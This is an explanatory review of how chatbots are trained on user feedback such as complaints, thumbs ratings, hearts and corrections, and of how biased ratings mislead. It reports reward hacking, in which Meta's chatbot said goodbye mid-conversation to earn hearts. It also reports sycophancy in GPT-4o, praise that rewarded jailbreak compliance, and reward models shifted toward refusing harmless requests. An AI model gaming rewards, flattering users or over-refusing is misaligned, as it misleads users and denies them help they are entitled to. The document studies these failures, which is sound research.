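Training a model to give more answers like the ones users praised and fewer like the ones they criticised could teach it to go along with inappropriate requests. Liu and colleagues measured how toxic users' prompts were and found that, in both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for complying with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were attempted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its safety rules, and the praise was encouragement to continue. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were also better written than average, so some of that praise was probably for good answers to difficult requests.

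Complaints can mislead, because users also complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat follow-ups, graded from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and it did about as well as reward models trained on paid annotators' comparisons. Before training, they found and corrected 572 complaints about justified refusals, or 0.3% of the data. In test cases where refusing was right, their smaller reward model favoured the refusal 90.4% of the time with these corrections, compared with 28.5% without them.

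On harmless requests, however, the reward model favoured the helpful answer only 72% of the time with the corrections, compared with 97% without them. A few hundred labels had shifted it a long way towards refusal, which made it less likely to favour answering harmful requests but more likely to favour refusing harmless ones.

### Whether complaints lead to better answers

A complaint may also explain how to fix the answer. To test whether this information helps, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 answers that users had criticised and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacements. It wrote one set from the original request alone, and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

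On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions scored out of 10, the complaints from WildChat data raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, they lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench's questions. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stray from clear instructions.

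In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that feedback is useful but the usual way of judging answers hides this. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about coding and mathematics, and had a model plant errors in them. For example, it might remove a condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised the faulty answer, with or without a short message explaining the fix. They ran the test with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then repeated it with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision resolved the issue.

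| Issues resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper's breakdown by type of error gives different averages for the small model on planted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gain is similar. Vaguer messages helped less. Saying only that the answer was wrong added about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. When the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, this message made the large model slightly worse.

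Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions side by side, without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it more often preferred the revision made without feedback, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one, with the rest tied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. The judge picked that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one when the errors were planted, but only 34% and 54% of the time when the complaints were real. Revisions made with feedback changed facts and logic more often, while those made without it more often changed tone and formatting, which the judge seems to have favored.

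The planted errors are strong evidence because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each answer. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether the error was gone, and their agreement with the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the judge could recognise a fix when it was told what to look for, but often missed the same fix otherwise.

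On the real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so the 89% and 53% are rough estimates. They also measure only whether a revision did what the user had asked. If the user was mistaken, a revision that repeated the mistake would count as a success, so the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer.

The reply also tested a different task. Its models revised an answer with the complaint in the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues' models had to answer new questions after training. A judge's bias toward polished answers may have hidden some improvement on WildBench, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't rescore those answers. Their results show that a complaint can help repair the answer it refers to. Whether the complaint improves later answers depends on how developers train on it.

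### Learning which words were wrong

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a method that needs no rewritten answer, reward model or outside judge. They call it self-distillation, because the model acts as its own teacher. The training software gives the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's follow-up added to the prompt and labelled as a future message. The model doesn't write anything new. The software just calculates how probable each token of the old answer has become, and compares that with its probability before. The difference is the token's advantage:

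*A* = log *p*(token | context, follow-up) − log *p*(token | context),

where the context is the conversation so far and the part of the answer before that token.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the comma after YES a probability of 60% at first, and gives it 3% once the objection is in the prompt. The comma's advantage is ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3. If the probability of YES rises from 70% to 77%, its advantage is about 0.1. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage and raises that of tokens with a positive one, so the model learns to stop after YES. A single penalty for the whole answer would also have lowered the probability of the correct word.

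Training uses a policy gradient, as Cursor's does, but with a separate number for each token in place of one reward for each suggestion. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The scores before and after training were:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
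| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The only clear loss was in the smaller model's mathematics and coding score. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the follow-up, and smaller models are worse at that. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly gained less than two points per test. The choice of conversations also mattered. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat, it gained less, and its mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

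The answers in the log came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so these users, unlike Cursor's, were criticising text that the model in training might never have written. But training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying GPT.

AlpacaEval uses a model as the judge, so a preference for polished answers could affect its results. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and the gains there were about one point. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in an outside comparison, *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained two models by self-distillation on simulated feedback while testing a method of their own. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Both models did worse than before on tasks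 with long inputs and long outputs. Researchers have an interest in beating rival methods, but the comparison suggests that self-distillation needs testing on each product's own tasks.

### Rewriting answers to suit the user

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a WildChat user had responded to an unsatisfactory answer by trying again with feedback, a model rewrote the answer to take the feedback into account. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt also included a persona, a short summary of what the user seemed to like, which a model had written from that user's past conversations. For example, a persona might include a preference for answers with statistics.

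A second version handles requests that never got a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one based on the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected examples. This version learns from what the same person said on other occasions rather than from a reaction to the answer.

A judge model compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and estimated which the user would prefer. Llama-3.1-8B, the starting model, won 32.5% of the comparisons. It won 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on persona-based scores. Ten people also judged 50 answers each, and preferred the two trained versions to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

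Users' feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 19.5 points in the first gain. Jin and colleagues trained another model on new answers that it had written without seeing the old answers or the feedback, and its win rate was 46.3%, so about 14 points came from the rest of the procedure. The procedure also used a reward model to discard weak rewrites and poor-quality requests. Without that filter, the gain from training on rewrites nearly vanished. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the reward model's scoring of answers to real users' requests.

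Rewriting takes more compute than self-distillation because a model has to generate and check a whole new answer. It can also introduce unrequested changes. Li and colleagues point out that a model asked to correct one fact may also change the style and layout, and training then treats those changes as improvements too. Self-distillation avoids this by scoring only the words already in the answer, but it can't show the model a complete example of a better one.

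Jin and colleagues also tried rewriting on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to the mistaken step but didn't correct it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the errors were because human annotators had already marked them, but real users will sometimes object to a correct step.

### Silence, new topics and personal taste

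Many conversations end after one answer. The user may have been satisfied, or may have given up. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described chatbots that stuck to the wrong interpretation however often users restated the request. Some also said they copied answers without checking them when they were busy or the stakes were low. Even users who keep talking let many mistakes pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot in which annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback.

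A user who hasn't noticed a mistake may thank the chatbot anyway. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a separate category for conversations that look successful because the user never caught the problem. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how such thanks can affect a model that trains every night on that day's work. The model shopped online for simulated customers, and a second model used their reactions to decide which attempts to train on. In three of five runs, the second model mistook one to three polite farewells, such as "thanks for trying", for signs of success. After one night of training on those failures, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything and never recovered.

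Kongsilp then changed the second model so that it first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and drew no lesson from silence or from a customer who moved on. Four of five runs then did well for two weeks, but later declined because so few lessons were left. Reading customers' reactions carefully couldn't help when the customers didn't know the result. In a customer-service test where they couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request, 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) offers a partial remedy by combining the user's reactions with a separate check that the task was completed. Average results improved across nine kinds of task, but the gains came mostly where users' reactions were informative, and results on some kinds of task got worse.

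A change of topic is nearly as hard to interpret as silence. Peng and colleagues checked a set of neutral follow-ups by hand and found that about 86% were new requests unrelated to the last answer. Such requests mostly have little effect in self-distillation. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages for the words of the email were close to zero. In other cases, a new topic produced slightly positive advantages, as if moving on were weak approval. That may be right on average, but it would also reward an answer that the user had given up on.

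Researchers disagree more about related questions. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive feedback because it suggests interest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a question as negative feedback if it asks about something the answer should have covered. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and then asks when it expires, the summary may have prompted a further question or left out an important date. One developer could therefore train on the message as positive feedback and another as negative.

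Even a clear request may be a matter of personal taste, like the one for vegan pasta. Li and colleagues split each message into parts and asked whether every good answer to the original request would need the change. A corrected fact passes that test, but a request for a kitchen analogy doesn't, because an answer can be good without one. Of the parts they extracted from real WildChat feedback, 19.4% were necessary corrections, 42.9% were optional refinements, and 37.7% gave no reliable direction. They trained one component on the necessary corrections and a second to decide when an answer would benefit from a refinement. With this method, Ministral3-14B scored 69.7 on IFEval, against 67.6 when they built both kinds of change into its default behaviour and 67.3 when they discarded the refinements.

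Most of their experiments with real feedback therefore involved small differences, but the conflict between users is large. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones. A model that shortens all its answers after each complaint about length will suit the second group but not the first. Keeping a separate persona for each user avoids that, but building one requires a history of conversations. When a new user asks for a shorter answer, the developer can't yet tell whether that user always likes short answers or was just in a hurry.

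## How are ratings and corrections used, and who gives them?

A developer who can't tell what a follow-up message means can ask the user for a judgement instead. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2023. Each answer had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and clicking either opened a text box. Users who asked the chatbot to try again could also say whether the second answer was better, worse or the same.

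### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

To train on thumbs, a developer labels each rated answer 1 for a thumbs-up or 0 for a thumbs-down. A reward model reads the conversation and gives the answer a score *r*, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability of approval:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(*r*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*)).

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, and a score of 2 means 88%. The penalty during training is −log of the probability the model gave to the user's actual rating. If the model predicted an 88% chance of approval, the penalty is 0.13 for a thumbs-up and 2.1 for a thumbs-down. Over many ratings, the model's predictions move towards the rate at which raters approve of similar answers, and the developer can use those predictions as a reward signal.

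A thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong. The answer may have been false, too long or a refusal, or the user may have been annoyed by something earlier in the conversation. Ratings also depend on the topic. If people who ask for birthday messages give more thumbs-ups than people who ask about tax, a reward model can predict many ratings by recognising the topic, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same tax question.

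Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from separate ratings instead of comparisons. They took a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had been chosen and 0 if it had been rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer in new pairs than one trained on the intact pairs. With more than 100,000 examples, the gap became marginal. The test conditions were more favourable than real use, where people rate few answers and usually see only one, because every conversation had a label from someone who had seen an alternative.

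Users can also approve of answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. The share of thumbs-ups was above average when this risk was moderate or severe, and also when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had expressed regret.

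The analysis can't show that users liked the distortion itself, since nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, a model trained only to get thumbs-ups could learn to tell people what they want to hear. This risk became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Comparisons

Comparisons avoid the problem of topic, because both answers respond to the same request from the same person. By May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. Developers usually train a reward model on such choices with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

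P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, and the adjustment is largest when the model had given the chosen answer a low probability.

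The scores therefore rank answers without showing whether any are good. A user who sees two wrong answers may pick the better written one. A choice also doesn't record how much the user cared. Suppose 60% of users prefer a long answer and 40% prefer a short one. The difference in scores that best fits these choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether the minority barely mind the length or find the long answer useless. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would give everyone the long answer. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, so when a user rates both answers the same, the developer has to discard that reply, count it as half a vote for each or use a more elaborate model.

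Reward models trained on preferences don't necessarily favour the harmful patterns in Claude's thumbs data, but they may not prevent them either. *Who's in Charge?* describes a test with 360 artificial conversations written to invite answers that take over the user's judgement. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from samples of increasing size. Picking from larger samples didn't reduce the share of problematic answers or substantially increase it.

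### Corrections and comments

A correction shows what the user thinks the answer should have been. Like a doctor's edit, it can serve as an example to imitate or as the preferred half of a pair. If the developer uses it as an example to imitate, training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log *p*(token | request, earlier tokens),

where the sum covers each token of the corrected answer. Suppose a chatbot says that a museum closes at five and a user writes that it closes at six. The model already considers most of the sentence likely, so the largest adjustment falls on the hour.

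With either method, the developer can't tell whether the user is right. Even if the museum does close at six, its hours may change next month, so the correction may belong in a database that the chatbot searches rather than in the model's parameters. The developer also can't tell whether the user checked the rest of the answer, and training on the whole corrected text treats every sentence the user left alone as correct. A correction may also contain information that the model never received, as the clinicians' edits did.

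Developers use written comments mainly to find problems. A person or a language model sorts the comments into groups, such as lost conversations, false statements and slow replies, and the company sends each group to a team that can deal with it. Teams repair software faults, and they may turn repeated errors on one subject into test questions or collect new training data in response. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI combined users' reports of false answers in ChatGPT with further labelled comparisons to train reward models, which helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

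Many comments are too vague for this. *Feedback by Design* cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, which found written feedback in fewer than 4% of them. The feedback included remarks such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". A developer can tell that the second remark is about style, but not which sentence the user disliked. Interviews with 16 regular chatbot users suggested several obstacles to better feedback. One was the difficulty of verifying an answer, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with it.

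By May 2024, ChatGPT had replaced the empty text box that followed a thumbs-down with a list of reasons. Such lists make complaints easier to count, but users can't select a problem the developer hasn't thought of.

The number of comments about a problem is also a poor guide to how serious it is. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, the 152 people who had sent OpenAI written comments did so mainly to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report faults and suggest features. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons, so a team that worked through comments in order of frequency would reach those concerns last.

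### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues at Meta chose to train a live chatbot on heart reactions from users, although it also had thumbs buttons. They had looked at which new users were still active in their second week, adjusting for factors such as first-day use. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. This supports hearts as a sign of satisfaction, but people who already enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. Training a model to get more hearts therefore won't necessarily increase retention.

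The researchers labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so the 0s include answers that users disliked, ignored, or liked without saying so. Only 0.1% of messages had hearts, so a random million would have contained about a thousand. The researchers therefore included more examples with hearts, bringing them to 100,000 of the million. As a result, the reward model's scores are higher than the true chance of a heart, but they can still rank answers.

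When Han and colleagues tested the reward model on later conversations, it scored answers with a heart above answers without one 85% of the time. The model seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone or style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to protect those refusals.

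The chatbot's training combined the hearts model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from expert annotators' comparisons. Each of the three had its own set of prompts. The chatbot generated four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that the reward model for that set scored highest. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

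| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to test prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from less than 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, whereas one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance. The aggressive version's gain, with an interval from 19% to 37%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

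Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. The helpfulness score, which came from another reward model, fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The extra hearts therefore came with some loss of helpfulness, though a 16% lower score doesn't mean that the chatbot became 16% less useful.

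The reward hacking arose because users often add a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time.

Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but their figures suggest that it started in the moderate one. The share of answers containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the moderate version replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

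As one remedy, they propose rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high. In their experiment, the hearts model alone chose among the answers to its own prompts, so an unhelpful farewell could be chosen. Under the proposed rule, a farewell would earn the reward only where the user could reasonably expect the conversation to end. They left this rule for future work and instead limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts.

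### How many people give ratings, and why

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are nearly as rare as hearts. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. That is about one rating for every two developers, even though the study included only those who had made more than ten requests. The same ratings covered 2% of conversations, since one conversation can include many turns, so figures from different products are comparable only if they count the same thing. Nam and colleagues think ratings were rare because people weren't motivated to interrupt their work.

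Most users also have little reason to expect anything in return. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, 11% said they had heard back from OpenAI, and almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reason for writing. Of the 78 respondents who hadn't used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 35% said they didn't know about them, which was the most common reason given.

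Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 76% had given a thumbs rating, 63% had judged a second attempt at an answer and 29% had written a comment. Many respondents knew the technology well. Before ChatGPT, 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools, and 21% had worked in a related field. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were small, at about 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

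The survey can't show what share of all users give feedback. The researchers recruited through social media, forums for active users and a paid survey site, where they screened for people who had given feedback. They say the sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor its raters. More than half of the respondents who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of turns in Google's logs, even allowing for the different products and ways of counting. The respondents were probably unusually keen, and some may have overestimated how often they gave ratings.

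Frequent users also count for more, even when everyone rates the same share of answers. If two people each rate one answer in a hundred, the one who receives 300 answers a month will leave thirty times as many ratings as the one who receives 10. This weighting is reasonable if the developer wants to know about the typical answer, but misleading if the developer wants to know how the typical user feels.

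### When raters differ from everyone else

Ratings misrepresent overall satisfaction when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, whereas a low response rate would do little harm if respondents were a random sample of users. Suppose 80% of a product's 10,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer receives 80 positive and 80 negative ratings, so half of the ratings are negative even though only 20% of users are dissatisfied.

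If *s* is the share of users who are satisfied, *a* is their response rate and *b* is the response rate of dissatisfied users, the share of positive ratings is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

Even with ten million users, the developer would receive 160,000 ratings of which a misleading 50% would still be positive. If the two groups' response rates were swapped, 94% of the ratings would be positive, even if nobody's opinion changed.

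Whether feedback is biased toward praise or criticism depends partly on how a product collects it. A heart button can record only approval, but written messages rarely include praise. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because satisfied people often just end the conversation.

Biased ratings can still help compare two versions of a product. If satisfied and dissatisfied users each keep responding at the same rate, the share of positive ratings rises whenever satisfaction does. In the example, raising satisfaction from 80% to 90% would raise the positive share from 50% to 69%. But if the developer makes the thumbs-down button more prominent and 8% of dissatisfied users respond, the positive share falls to 33% while satisfaction stays at 80%. A model can also affect the response rate. When Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often, it may have gained heart reactions by giving contented users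 more occasions to leave them, without making anyone more contented.

The clearest evidence that people with moderate views often leave no rating comes from a 2006 study of LaunchCast, an internet radio service run by Yahoo!. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the study. Listeners could rate the song that was playing from one to five, and their ratings influenced what they heard next. The researchers asked 5,400 listeners how often they rated songs, depending on how much they liked them.

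| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rated such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

These percentages are self-reported, and they are far higher than they would be for ordinary listeners because everyone in the group had already rated at least ten songs. Even so, people reported rating songs they felt neutral about less often than songs they felt strongly about. A song that leaves most listeners indifferent could therefore get ratings mainly from the few who love or hate it.

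Marlin and colleagues then gave each listener ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for these songs than for the songs the same listeners had chosen to rate on the radio service. When a listener had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so harsher judging alone doesn't explain the difference.

The gap arose because listeners were more likely to rate songs they loved, and the service was more likely to play songs that suited them. Chatbot ratings probably have a similar bias, since people who get poor answers to legal questions may stop asking them, leaving ratings from subjects the chatbot handles well. In the music study, assigning songs at random removed the bias in which songs were rated, but the participants were still self-selected because they had all clicked a link to join.

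A developer can correct for selection if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on information the developer has. Statisticians then call the ratings "missing at random". Suppose that 4% of daily users and 1% of weekly users respond, and that within each group satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to do so. The logs show who belongs to which group, so the developer can count each weekly user's rating four times. Ratings are not missing at random if the chance that one is missing depends on the missing opinion itself, and 65% of the LaunchCast listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

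In the example with 10,000 users, dividing the 80 positive ratings by 1% and the 80 negative ones by 4% would recover the true figures of 8,000 and 2,000. But the developer can't know those response rates without knowing what the silent users thought. The developer could find out by questioning a random sample of users, provided that most of them answer. Making everyone answer would equalise the rates, but some answers might be careless.

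Marlin and colleagues instead built a model that estimated both people's tastes and how their opinions affected whether they gave a rating. They trained it on ratings that listeners had chosen to give and tested it on the randomly assigned songs. It predicted the ratings of those songs significantly better than a model that assumed ratings were missing at random. Testing it on more self-chosen ratings would have introduced the same bias as in the training data.

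Selection can also make trends hard to interpret. Among rated conversations with Claude, the share in which the chatbot might undermine the user's judgement rose between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* offers several explanations, including that better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose that of 1,000 monthly ratings, 100 concern troubling personal conversations and 900 concern things like broken code. If a better model halves those 900, the troubling conversations will rise from 10% to about 18% of the ratings, although their number hasn't changed.

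## When ratings and behaviour disagree, which should a developer trust?

Even if every user left a rating, the developer would know only what users thought at the time. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay might hand in the whole draft, give it a thumbs-up and then fail an exam on the same subject. Handing in the draft is behaviour and the thumbs-up shows approval at that moment, while the exam result is evidence of whether the help served the student later.

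Behaviour may not reflect this third thing because people do things they later regret, or take the easiest option. Ratings may not reflect it because users often give them before the consequences appear, or can't see the mistake. When the two disagree, at least one is a poor guide to what the developer wants to know. Both can also mislead when they agree, as they did with the student's essay.

### Engagement and satisfaction

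In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested whether engagement, meaning how much people use and interact with a product, is related to satisfaction. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, to six recommendation algorithms and followed each person for a month.

Two of the algorithms used the same mathematical method to predict different things. One predicted the star rating a user would give a film. The other predicted whether the user would click for details, add the film to a wishlist or rate it at least four stars, so its target was mostly behavioural but included explicit ratings. A third algorithm combined the two predictions and adjusted their weights as users responded. A fourth favoured the kinds of recommendations that had preceded a return visit within a week.

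| What the algorithm aimed for | Front-page views per user | Further pages viewed per user | Front-page views with a positive action | Front-page views with a negative action | Average satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High predicted rating | 9.6 | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.89 |
| Likely positive action | 13.1 | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% | 3.03 |
| Both | 14.1 | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 3.00 |
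| Return within a week | 10.5 | 35.2 | 10.1% | 4.1% | 2.62 |

A negative action was a rating of 3.5 stars or lower, or a click on "not interested". Aiming for positive actions doubled the share of front-page views that drew one, but the share that drew a negative action rose more than two and a half times. The survey found no statistically significant differences in satisfaction, but with only about 60 answers per algorithm, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

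Zhao and colleagues found that people who viewed more pages beyond the front page tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were still looking for something to watch. A developer who tracked only page views would have counted the 74% rise in views of these pages as a success. The combined algorithm kept the extra front-page activity without significantly increasing views of later pages.

Rewarding return visits was meant to capture a longer-term benefit, but it didn't bring people back more often, and its satisfaction score was the lowest of the six, though not significantly so. People return to a film site for many reasons, such as having a free evening, so a return is weak evidence of how good last week's recommendations were. Zhao and colleagues also thought their model might have been too simple to learn from such a delayed signal.

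MovieLens users rate films all the time, but social networks seldom ask people what they think of a post. In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a post for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

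People said they liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers typically vary), and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first.

The political tweets the ranking selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its selections expressed more hostility towards readers' political opponents and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents.

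Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so tweets, putting the ones that person wanted first. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ranking's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke those ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the reader seeing more tweets from their own side. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

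The audit didn't measure whether either ranking was better for people in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months, so the immediate effects may fade.

More recent evidence suggests that a platform can move away from ranking by engagement without becoming less enjoyable. A two-month experiment compared a feed ranked by engagement, a feed with the newest posts first, and a feed that showed fewer toxic posts and gave less prominence to people who post extremely often (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people's enjoyment held up in weekly surveys.

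Different kinds of engagement may also need different treatment. 404 Media (2026) reports on a study of X (formerly Twitter), which again found that the ranking put engagement first and conflicted with users' values. Ziv Epstein, a co-author of the study, attributed this partly to differences between types of engagement. A furious reply and a saved article both count as engagement, but only the saved article suggests that the person wants more of the same.

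### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

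OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

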